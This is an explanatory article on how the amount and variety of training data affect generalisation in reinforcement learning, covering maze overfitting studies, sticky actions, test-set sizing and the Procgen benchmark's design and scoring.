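# How the amount of training data affects generalisation in reinforcement learning, and how procedurally generated benchmarks measure it

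## What counts as training data, and as generalisation, in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Generalisation is the ability to do well in situations that did not come up during training. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that programs that had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed catastrophically on the eleventh. More training data ought to help, as it does elsewhere in machine learning, but in reinforcement learning "more data" can mean several things.

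### The basic terms, in one maze game

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a small game. In its simplest version, the player moves around a 9-by-9 grid room containing five objects. Two diamonds are worth +1 each, a bomb and a thunderbolt are worth −1 each, and a key is worth +0.1 and ends the game. The player loses 0.01 points for bumping into a wall. If the player has not taken the key within 200 moves, they lose 1 point and the game ends. The highest possible score is 2.1, which requires collecting both diamonds and then the key.

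The agent is the learning system, and its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in an image of the room and gives a probability to each of five actions (up, down, left, right, stay). A timestep consists of one observation and one action. An episode is a run from start to end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. In one episode, on a harder version with inner walls, an agent took a diamond near its starting square (+1), bumped into walls nearly fifty times without getting out of the corner (about −0.5), and ran out of time (−1), for a return of about −0.5.

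A level is one fixed arrangement of walls, objects and starting square. A generator builds each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. The environment is the game with all its possible levels. Because new seeds are easy to produce, a researcher can train the agent on one list of seeds and test it on another.

Most experiments on this question train the policy with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm. PPO runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, then updates the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It trains on each batch several times but limits how much the policy can change before it collects the next one.

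### Timesteps, episodes and levels

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the size of the data set is usually one number. A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own data by playing, and it can keep producing data without ever meeting a new level. Its training data therefore has three measures: timesteps (how much experience the agent has had), episodes (how many times it has started over) and different levels (how many situations that experience came from).

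The three can come apart by a very wide margin. Zhang and colleagues trained some of their maze agents on just ten levels for about a billion timesteps. A different maze agent, which *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes, steers a mouse to a piece of cheese. It had 100,000 levels and 200 million timesteps. In the same game, according to *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), an episode lasts at most 500 timesteps. At the far end, Cobbe and colleagues gave one agent a fresh random level of CoinRun, a running-and-jumping game, in every episode. The step limits put a floor under the number of episodes in the two maze runs:

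| Training run | Different levels | Timesteps | Episodes | Average plays per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with diamonds (Zhang and colleagues) | 10 | about 1 billion | at least 5 million | at least 500,000 |
| Mouse and cheese (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*) | 100,000 | 200 million | at least 400,000 | at least 4 |
| CoinRun, new level each time (Cobbe and colleagues) | about 2 million | 256 million | about 2 million | about 1 |

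The first agent had by far the most experience, but also the least varied. It earned a perfect 2.1 on its ten training levels but averaged about −0.1 on new ones.

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) points out that a simulator is a fixed program, usually a deterministic one, and that the seed is its only source of randomness. If the seed is fixed, an agent that plays for long enough will exhaust that randomness. Its five-hundred-thousandth visit to a level teaches it very little that it could not have learned earlier.

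### Why the question waited so long

For years, Atari games were the standard test. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a platform on which agents play games made for the Atari 2600 console. Each agent trained on a game for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on 500 episodes of the same game with learning switched off. The researchers tuned their methods on five games and reported results on fifty others. These held-out games guarded only against tuning a method to particular games, since each agent was still tested on the game it had trained on.

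The custom had a basis in reinforcement learning theory, which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, normally describes one continuous process with no separate test stage, in which the agent tries to gather as much reward as it can. The training score is the right measure for an agent that will only ever be used in its training environment, but not for one that will be used elsewhere.

One warning sign came from Brute, a search method that looks for a good fixed sequence of button presses and never looks at the screen. At one point it beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. In 2018 several groups tested directly whether agents generalised beyond the settings they trained in. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) evaluated DQN, a classic deep-learning algorithm for Atari, on alternative modes of the same games and found signs that it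 had overspecialised to the mode it trained on. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level, but often did worse than a random policy on other levels.

Atari was still the most widely used benchmark for agents that learn from screen images when Blüml, Tatai and colleagues altered its games to make them easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). In one game, they stopped all the traffic on a road the player has to cross. Human players who had practised briefly on the originals improved on 13 of 15 altered games. The most robust of the standard image-based agents, trained with an algorithm called IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

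### A formal model of an environment with many levels

To say precisely what the agent should be good at, one needs a model in which "the game" and "the level" are different objects. The usual one is the contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The contextual version adds a context, which researchers draw at the start of an episode and which stays fixed until the end. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

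$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c)).$$

In the maze game, $S'$ is the set of possible positions of everything in the room, and $A$ is the set of five actions. $O$ is the set of images the agent can receive, and $\phi$ is the function that produces the image from the state and the context. $R$ gives the rewards, and $T$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. $C$ is the set of contexts, which here are the seeds. $p(s'|c)$ is the probability of a starting state given the seed, and $p(c)$ is the probability of each seed. $T$ gives zero probability to any transition that changes $c$, so the maze stays the same throughout an episode.

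The agent does not need to know the context: in the maze, the player sees the room but not the seed. The context can also be something other than a seed. Kirk and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where each patient is a context because patients respond differently to the same drug, and generalising means treating a patient new to the system. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes the model as the framework of most work in the area, with methods differing mainly in how they use the context and whether the agent can observe it.

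Next come two sets of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$ for practice and $C_{\text{test}}$ for scoring. The notation $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$ means the same game restricted to the training levels, with the probabilities rescaled so that they again add up to one. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right],$$

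or in words: draw a level, let the policy play it, note the return it can expect there, and average over all levels according to how often each comes up. The task that Kirk and colleagues call zero-shot policy transfer is to find the policy with the highest value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

after practising only on $\mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}$. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test levels before it is scored. The definition also fixes a budget of $N_s$ timesteps and $N_e$ episodes for practice. So the three meanings of "amount of data" are three separate entries in the problem: $N_s$, $N_e$ and the size of $C_{\text{train}}$. For Procgen, a suite of sixteen games with generated levels, Kirk and colleagues give the standard setting as 25 million timesteps, no limit on episodes, and 200 levels.

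### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of how much an agent loses on new levels is the difference between two averages:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

The generalisation gap is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels. For the maze agents with ten training levels, the gap is 2.1 − (−0.1) = 2.2. This exceeds the game's maximum score because the agents played the training levels perfectly but scored below zero on the test levels. Nobody can play every possible level, so both averages are estimates. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, for instance, always used 100 test seeds.

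A policy can score higher on its training levels than on test levels even when both come from the same generator. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, note that maximising the training return typically leads to this kind of overfitting when there are few training environments. The average return over a few levels is a rough estimate of the average over all the levels. Training selects a policy for which this estimate is high, partly because of peculiarities of those few levels.

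The gap between training and test scores does not measure how well an agent plays. In the maze game, an untrained agent wanders until time runs out and scores below zero on both training and test levels, so its gap is roughly zero. Agents trained on 10,000 levels scored 2.1 on both, so their gap was also zero to one decimal place.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, and found that some of its games showed a small gap between training and test scores only because agents did poorly on both. To measure the score an agent can get without any visual information, they also trained policies that could not see the screen. In Procgen's maze game, such a policy earns about 5 points out of 10 at the easy setting and 4 at the hard one. An agent that scored 5 on easy mazes in both training and testing would therefore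 have no gap, but its scores would not show that it had learned to use what it sees.

The gap between training and test scores can also mislead when both agents are competent. In the CoinRun experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, a small network trained on 16,000 levels scored 89.2 out of 100 on those levels and 87.6 on new ones. A larger network trained on only 4,000 levels scored 97.7 and 95.9. The small network has a slightly smaller gap (1.7 against 1.8) but scores about eight points lower on new levels. If the training and test sets are identical, as on Atari, the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned.

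Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging algorithms first by their test return and second by the gap. They still find the gap useful because benchmark games seldom resemble the job an agent will eventually do, so someone choosing an algorithm for a new setting may accept a somewhat lower test score in exchange for a training score they can trust. That seems right, but only when choosing among agents that already do well on new levels.

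### New levels from the same source, or from another one

A test can be new to the agent in two ways. An in-distribution test uses levels the agent has not seen, made by the same generator with the same settings as the training levels. An out-of-distribution test uses levels or environments from a different source, such as a generator that makes larger mazes than any in training, or a real robot after practice in a simulator. Some studies now measure both. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), for example, defines one set of contexts for training, one for testing within the training distribution and one for testing outside it.

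If training and test levels come from the same source, each extra training level makes the training set a better sample of what the test will contain, and with enough levels the average training and test scores should converge. More training levels don't guarantee this if the test levels come from a different source. For example, a generator that builds only small mazes won't produce a large one, no matter how many seeds it is given.

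The gap between training and test scores is also harder to interpret when the levels come from different sources, because the test levels may be harder or easier than the training levels. A drop in score can then reflect difficulty instead of overfitting, and easier test levels can hide a failure to generalise. Added difficulty is a poor explanation for the agents' drops in score on the simplified Atari games of Blüml and colleagues, because the altered games were easier for people in nearly every case.

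## How are training and test conditions kept apart?

A score on new levels is weak evidence of generalisation if information about those levels has leaked into training or the researcher's choices. Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this, and each detects some kinds of overfitting but misses others.

### Scoring over many sampled environments

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) worried more about the agent's designer than about the agent. Designers usually have access to the simulator, so they can try any number of learning rates and starting values before reporting a score. In the extreme case, a designer could hard-code the best policy for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, and beat every program that actually learns. Whiteson and colleagues called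 this environment overfitting, meaning that the learning algorithm itself, and not just the policy it produces, fits one environment at the expense of others it should work in.

Their remedy was to score algorithms over a distribution of environments, $G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$, where $\Theta$ is a set of environments and $\mu$ gives the probability of drawing each one. In a helicopter-hovering contest, for example, every trial had a different wind, unknown to the agent in advance. In the open version, designers know $G$ and can draw from it as often as they like, but the evaluator draws fresh environments for the test. In the secret version, designers get only a fixed sample, which also stops them from tailoring an algorithm to $G$ when $G$ is just a rough model of the real conditions. The secret version suits competitions better than everyday research because it needs a trusted third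 party to keep $G$ secret.

To try out the idea, the researchers compared two versions of a method that divides the range of possible observations into cells. One needs the range in advance, while the other stretches its cells as new observations come in. Stretching has no advantage on a single environment, because the designer can look up the range. They therefore randomised three standard environments, tuned 3,024 configurations of each version on 25 sampled environments, and ran the best ones on 100 others. The adaptive version clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched a third version that received the correct range each time.

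Whiteson and colleagues thought that ordinary overfitting to data was not usually a problem in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply fresh data for every evaluation. Their reasoning holds only if the fresh data includes new levels.

### Random starts and sticky actions

Atari games had no distribution of levels to draw from. Each game always began in the same state, and the same button presses always led to the same result. Brute, a search method that doesn't use the screen image, exploited this by storing the sequences it had tried and replaying the best one with occasional random changes. Researchers added randomness to the games to stop such methods.

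One approach was to vary the start of each episode, either by making the agent wait a random number of steps before acting or by having it take over partway through a game that a person had played. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the rest of the episode stays fully predictable, so methods like Brute still do well. Waiting also has no effect in some games, such as Freeway, and an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can't reach the full score of 21.

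They proposed sticky actions instead. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at timestep $t$, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma, \\ a_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma. \end{cases}$$

The stickiness $\varsigma$ is the chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They set it to 0.25 and compared Brute with DQN, the deep-learning algorithm:

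| Game | Brute, no stickiness | Brute, sticky | DQN, no stickiness | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions ruin a memorised sequence of button presses but barely affect an agent that reacts to the screen. However, such an agent may still have learned only the levels it trained on.

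### A maze study with separate test levels

In April 2018, Zhang and colleagues tested directly for that second kind of overfitting, using the maze game with diamonds and a key. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels and tested them on different levels. Their training algorithm, A3C, runs several copies of the game at once, each with a "worker" that plays and sends updates to a shared network. Four workers trained the network. A fifth, the test worker, repeatedly fetched the latest network and played the test levels with it, but never sent updates back. The researchers could therefore follow the test score throughout training without the test levels influencing the agent.

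For each condition they ran 20 training jobs with varying network designs and ranked them by training score. These are the average scores of the top three in the simplest maze, where the maximum is 2.1:

| Training levels | Training score, both network types | Test score, convolutional | Test score, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
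| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The training score is perfect in every row, so it can't be used to tell how many levels an agent needs or how the two types of network differ. Unlike a fully connected network, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which suits a game where a diamond is worth +1 wherever it lies. In larger mazes with obstacles or tunnels, test scores were lower, though training scores still reached the maximum.

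The researchers then tested how much an agent could memorise by flipping the sign of each object's reward in the training levels with probability $p$, so a diamond might subtract a point and a bomb might add one. The seed determined the flips, so a given level had the same rewards on every visit. They rescaled the rewards to keep the maximum at 2.1 and left the test levels unchanged. At $p = 0.5$, an object's appearance no longer predicts its value during training, and an agent can do well there only by remembering which objects are good in which level.

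Convolutional agents trained on 1,000 of these random levels still averaged 2.0 on them, but −0.1 on the test levels. With 10,000 random levels, the training score fell to 1.2, still far above the negative score of an untrained agent. A near-perfect score on 1,000 training levels is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent has learned anything it can use on other levels.

### Why the added randomness missed the overfitting

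Zhang and colleagues next checked whether the methods used to add randomness to Atari games would have detected these agents' overfitting. They took agents trained without added randomness and scored them again on their training levels with sticky actions, random starting squares, or both. Agents that failed on the test levels still scored highly.

The researchers traced individual episodes to find out why. In one, an agent with only ten training levels tried to move right, but the game repeated its previous action and moved it up. The agent stepped back down and carried on. It had memorised something like a lookup table, with a good move for each part of each maze, rather than a fixed sequence of moves. Its policy was also partly random during training, so it had probably visited the neighbouring squares before, including the one it was moved to.

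Some agents could cope even with a stickiness of 0.99, because the move they had chosen one step earlier was usually still sensible. A variant repeats the last *executed* action, $A_{t-1}$, instead of the last chosen one. At 0.99 this stopped every agent, since the game kept repeating the initial "stay" almost indefinitely. But the variant hurt agents that generalised well as much as those that didn't, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

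Random starts are a bigger disturbance. When the researchers moved the ten-level agent to a new square in a maze it normally solved, it spent all 200 moves stuck in a corner. They judged random starts the better check for their mazes, but random starts did not expose memorisation when the rewards were random. An agent trained on 1,000 random-reward levels had memorised which objects were good in each maze. It could still recognise the maze from a new starting square, and it had learned to find its way around from anywhere.

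Using the same devices during training raised test scores only a little, and in the simplest mazes agents could still fit random rewards almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that even noisy environments need separate test levels.

### Splitting by seed, by level, by game mode and by physical setting

Splitting levels by seed makes it easy to generate many test levels, but some evaluations use only a few. *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* describes a contest that the game-engine company Unity ran on Obstacle Tower, a game with generated floors. Agents had 100 towers for practice and five for the test, all generated by the same rules. A split like this detects memorisation of particular levels, but not reliance on features that all the generator's levels share.

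Hand-made levels are scarcer than procedurally generated ones. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) took 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and reserved 11 for testing. The games group their levels into zones, and those in the same zone tend to share objects and textures. The researchers picked zones at random and held out one level from each, so the test levels contained mostly familiar objects in unfamiliar layouts.

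Agents could practise on each test level for a million timesteps, about 18 hours of game time, so the test was not zero-shot. Their score was the average over all the episodes in that period. Reaching the end of a level earned 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. PPO scored 1,489 when trained from scratch on each test level and 3,128 when it had first trained on all the training levels, so the earlier training helped. People scored 7,438 after two hours on the training levels and an hour on each test level.

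The practice period makes these scores harder to interpret, because they reflect both what an agent had already learned and how fast it learned the new level. A simple script called JERK, which ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have earned the most reward, scored 1,904, beating PPO trained from scratch. Cobbe and colleagues name the Sonic benchmark as the most direct inspiration for their work on CoinRun, where the agent gets no practice on the test levels.

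Alternative versions of a game can also separate training from test. Many Atari games came with versions that, for example, change the speed of the traffic or hide some of the objects. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default versions of four games and tested it on nine other versions. They also trained new agents from scratch on each of the nine, which shows how well DQN could have done there. In a version of Freeway where vehicles switch between two speeds, the agent trained on the default version scored 15.8 and the new agent scored 29.9. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the scores were 259 and 754. Since the new agents scored higher, the difficulty of these versions alone can't explain the low scores of the agents trained on the defaults. The comparison is uninformative where both agents fail, as in one Freeway version where they scored 0.1 and 0.0.

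Game designers made the modes to entertain people, so researchers could not have shaped them to favour an algorithm. But games with alternative versions average fewer than ten each, which is too few to show how generalisation changes with the number of training levels.

A split by physical setting gives the researcher more control. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built three versions of each of six control tasks, then trained agents on each version and tested them on all three. In the pendulum task, the default version fixes the pendulum's length and mass at 1. The random version draws each from 0.75 to 1.25 at the start of every episode, and the extreme version draws each from either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5.

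PPO with a simple network succeeded in 78% of episodes when trained and tested on the default version, and in 71% when trained and tested on the random version. Its combined score on three tests outside the training range was 48%. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the same three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. Part of the drop may come from harder settings. The random version supplies new settings in every episode, so the experiment measures the effect of the range of training conditions, not their number.

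### What a seed can and cannot control

Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols for games that generate their levels from seeds alone. The agent trains on a single level, on a small random set of levels, or on every level except a few that the researcher holds out. The researcher then tests the agent on the full range of levels in the first two protocols, and on the held-out levels in the third.

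"A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning" found no examples of the single-level protocol among environments where only a random seed controls the level, probably because generalising from one level is so hard. The small-set protocol, which Procgen uses, tests whether an agent can learn a general skill from limited experience. Holding out a few levels from an otherwise unlimited supply is a weaker test that mainly rules out memorisation. The survey still recommends it as the minimum standard throughout reinforcement learning, because it is better than testing on the training levels.

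In all three protocols the researcher controls only the number of levels. A seed fixes the layout, the enemies and the colours all at once, so nobody can ask for a level that differs from the training levels in one chosen respect. If the environment exposes its settings, as Packer's does, more precise tests become possible. Kirk's group illustrate them with an agent that trains under varying friction and gravity. In some training levels, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1. In others, gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. The two never depart from 1 together. There are then three kinds of test:

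| Kind of test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | friction 0.5, gravity 1 | Nothing outside the training conditions |
| Combinatorial interpolation | friction 0.5, gravity 0.5 | Two familiar values in an unfamiliar combination |
| Extrapolation | friction 1.1, gravity 1.5 | Values outside the training range |

An agent could pass the first test and fail the second because it never had to handle low friction and low gravity at once. A seed-based benchmark would not reveal this unless someone identified which levels contained new combinations. Kirk and colleagues therefore favour environments that generate part of each level but let the researcher control the important settings. They see no reason to expect standard algorithms to extrapolate without additional prior knowledge or some means of adapting.

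### Why tuning needs a third set of levels

Training adjusts the network's weights, but the researcher chooses the network's size, the learning rate and when to stop. If the researcher makes these choices by comparing test scores, the test levels in effect become training data.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 20 versions of an algorithm all have a true success rate of 70%, and the researcher tests each one on a different set of 100 levels. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. The best of the 20 scores is, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, so the best-scoring version will appear to succeed nearly 79% of the time although it is no better than the others. Testing every version on the same 100 levels usually reduces the bias, because an easy set of levels raises all their scores, but doesn't remove it.

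Choosing by training score avoids this problem but can miss differences in generalisation. In the maze study, the convolutional and fully connected networks both scored a perfect 2.1 on 1,000 training levels, but on new levels the convolutional one scored 2.0 and the fully connected one 1.6. The training score can even favour the network that generalises worse. With 10,000 levels and a fifth of the reward signs flipped, the fully connected network scored slightly higher in training (1.7 against 1.6) but slightly lower on the test levels (1.4 against 1.5).

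The solution is a third set, the validation set. The agent trains on the training set, the researcher compares versions of it on the validation set, and the chosen version runs once on the test set. The 2011 experiment used 25 environments for tuning and 100 others for testing. OpenAI's contest on the Sonic games also needed a separate test set. Teams submitted about 20 entries each and watched their scores on five leaderboard levels. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest Results*, entrants could easily overfit to those five, so the company ranked the ten leading teams on 11 different levels.

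Research papers have been less consistent. The Atari platform came with a separate set of games for tuning, but Machado and colleagues found that some later studies tuned on every game, or even separately for each game. They also criticised saving the best policy from a training run and reporting the score used to select it. That score is biased upwards because the policy may have been selected partly through luck, so they recommend evaluating it a second time.

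### How many test levels a score needs

Even a perfectly separate test set gives only an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off it is likely to be. If a policy has a true success rate of $p$, and $\hat{p}$ is its success rate over $n$ independently drawn levels, with one attempt at each, then

$$P\left(|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

To be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the right-hand side to 0.05. Solving for $n$ gives

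$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 738.$$

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of levels, so halving it takes four times as many. For the test sets in this section, the formula gives the following margins:

| Test levels | Where this number occurs | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Obstacle Tower contest | ±61 points |
| 11 | Sonic benchmark | ±41 points |
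| 100 | Whiteson and colleagues | ±14 points |
| 738 | | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | Packer and colleagues | ±4.3 points |

Some of these studies reported scores other than success rates, and for those the margin is a percentage of the range of possible scores. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a conservative estimate, because it holds whatever the true rate is. The usual normal approximation gives 385 levels for the same 5-point margin when the true rate is 50%, and about 140 when it is 90%. Five or eleven levels are too few by either method.

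The calculation assumes that nobody used the test levels to choose the policy, so it doesn't apply to training scores, however many training levels there are. It can be extended to policies chosen using the test levels, but this takes more levels. To estimate the success rates of all 3,024 configurations from the 2011 experiment to within 5 points at once, a researcher would need about 2,340 levels instead of 738. Comparing two agents also takes more levels, because if both play the same 738, the margin on the difference between them is 10 points instead of 5.

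Replaying the same test levels does little to improve an estimate of performance on other levels. A thousand episodes on five towers would give a precise score for those five towers but leave the uncertainty about other towers almost unchanged. The 1,000 test episodes that Packer and colleagues used on the random version do count as separate samples, because each had newly drawn settings.

More test levels also can't make up for too few training runs. An algorithm produces a different policy each time it trains, and each test measures only one of those policies. Across five runs, PPO's average success rate on the random versions had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, which added more uncertainty than sampling 1,000 test episodes did. Reducing this uncertainty means training more agents, which takes far more computation than testing them. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) observe in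 *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that experiments now commonly cover dozens of tasks with the equivalent of 30 days of experience on each, and that this scale often conflicts with the need for statistical evidence.

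## How do procedurally generated benchmarks work?

The Sonic benchmark had 58 levels, but accurate testing alone can require several hundred. Procedurally generated benchmarks avoid this shortage by using a program to create as many levels as an experiment needs. The program's design determines what agents can learn from the levels and what a test on new levels measures.

### From a seed to a CoinRun level

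Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun as a simple game for measuring generalisation. The player's character starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Deadly saws, chasms and pacing enemies lie in between. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 timesteps. An agent that plays well finishes a level in 50 to 500 timesteps.

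In outline, the generator turns a seed into a level like this:

1. The seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a sequence of numbers that look random but are always the same for that seed. Every later choice uses numbers from this sequence.
2. The program picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely.
3. It picks the number of sections in the level and the length and height of each one, within limits that depend on the difficulty.
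4. It fills the sections with platforms, crates and obstacles. The difficulty also affects how often obstacles appear.
5. It picks the graphics and the background.

CoinRun generates each level from a seed and accepts 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion. A researcher can set the exact number of training levels by choosing how many seeds to use, without changing anything else. Even the agent that got a new level in every episode played only about 2 million levels, so a randomly chosen test level had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having appeared in its training.

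The number of seeds is only an upper limit on the number of different levels, because two seeds can produce identical or nearly identical levels.

Mixing difficulties also helps agents get started, since they can earn rewards on easy levels before they can finish hard ones. Cobbe and colleagues later tested training without easy levels. They picked one especially hard level from each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone. After 200 million timesteps, the average return was zero in all eight games, because an untrained agent almost never finds a reward on such a level by chance.

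### Procgen's sixteen games

CoinRun is a single game, and results from it might not hold elsewhere. Procgen, which OpenAI released in December 2019, combines a revised CoinRun with fifteen other games. The graphics and backgrounds vary in all of them, along with the following:

| Game | The player's task | What else the generator varies |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Sections, crates, obstacles |
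| StarPilot | Shoot enemies and dodge their fire | Types and timing of enemies and obstacles |
| CaveFlyer | Fly through caves to a friendly ship | Caves, enemies, targets, goal |
| Dodgeball | Hit all enemies with balls | Walls, number and position of enemies |
| FruitBot | Collect fruit and avoid other objects | Barriers, gaps, gates, objects |
| Chaser | Collect orbs while enemies give chase | Maze, positions of stars and enemies |
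| Miner | Dig for diamonds under falling boulders | Positions of boulders, diamonds and exit |
| Jumper | Find a carrot with the help of a compass | Terrain, spikes |
| Leaper | Cross a road and a river | Number of lanes, timing of cars and logs |
| Maze | Guide a mouse to cheese | Size and layout of the maze |
| BigFish | Eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones | Timing and position of fish |
| Heist | Collect keys to reach a gem | Maze, locks, keys |
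| Climber | Climb platforms and collect stars | Platforms, stars, enemies |
| Plunder | Sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones | Types, timing and position of ships |
| Ninja | Jump across ledges to a mushroom | Ledges, bombs |
| BossFight | Destroy a large starship | Its health and attacks, position of meteors |

Three of the games build their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells and goes through the walls in random order, removing each one that separates two areas not yet connected. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells. In Chaser, the generator then removes more walls until there are no dead ends. Kruskal's algorithm can produce only 192 different mazes on a 3-by-3 grid, so many seeds produce the same small layout, while a large grid has far more possible layouts than there are seeds.

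In every game the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions, so researchers can use the same network and settings across games. Many of the actions are redundant. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, counted between 4 and 11 actions with distinct effects, depending on the game.

Cobbe and colleagues wanted the games to test visual recognition and quick reactions, so the standard versions need little or no memory. They believe that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable, though the generators don't guarantee it. Each game has an easy and a hard mode, which produce different ranges of levels, but both modes include some simple levels and some difficult ones.

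### The protocol and the normalised return

Procgen's test of generalisation covers the full range of levels, so it could include a training level by chance, but with so many seeds this hardly matters. Cobbe and colleagues recommend these settings:

| | Hard mode | Easy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Timesteps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Average timesteps per training level | 400,000 | 125,000 |
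| Computing time per game | about 24 GPU-hours | about 3 GPU-hours |

OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) uses 500 training levels to test generalisation because it reports that agents begin to generalise at 500 to 1,000 levels in every game in the suite. A second test measures how quickly agents learn and uses the full range of levels for both training and testing.

A good score is 10 points in CoinRun but 40 in BigFish, so averaging across games requires a common scale. The normalised return is

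$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

where $R$ is the agent's average return and the other two values are constants for each game and mode. $R_{\min}$ is the score of a policy trained without being able to see the screen. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score in eleven of the games. In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, it is the average of the highest achievable scores over many generated levels. StarPilot and FruitBot have no obvious practical maximum, so Cobbe and colleagues used the score that PPO reached after 8 billion timesteps.

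In CoinRun, $R_{\min}$ is 5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10. After a short training run of 8 million timesteps on 200 levels, Keshari's PPO agents averaged 5.72 on new levels, which gives

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{5.72 - 5}{10 - 5} \approx 0.14.$$

The coin is worth 10 points, so these agents collected it in about 57% of episodes. Their normalised return is much lower because even a policy that receives no observations collects the coin in half of episodes.

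Zero on this scale is the score of the policy that trained without seeing the screen, not the score of random play. Pressing buttons at random in CoinRun earned 3.28 points, a normalised return of −0.34. The policy that could not see the screen did better because it could learn from training, for instance, that moving right usually earns reward. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes zero as equivalent to a random policy, which makes low scores look closer to random play than they are.

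The protocol also does not specify how the agent should choose its actions during the test. The agent can either sample an action according to the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari tried both with the same trained networks. In Miner, sampling earned 5.93 points, while always taking the most probable action earned 0.60, below the 1.17 from random play. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action was better, at 25.79 against 22.89. No simple correction can convert one kind of score into the other, so comparing results between papers is fair only if the agents chose actions in the same way. Keshari checked the code behind twelve earlier Procgen studies and found that nine sampled actions without an explicit setting for it in the evaluation.

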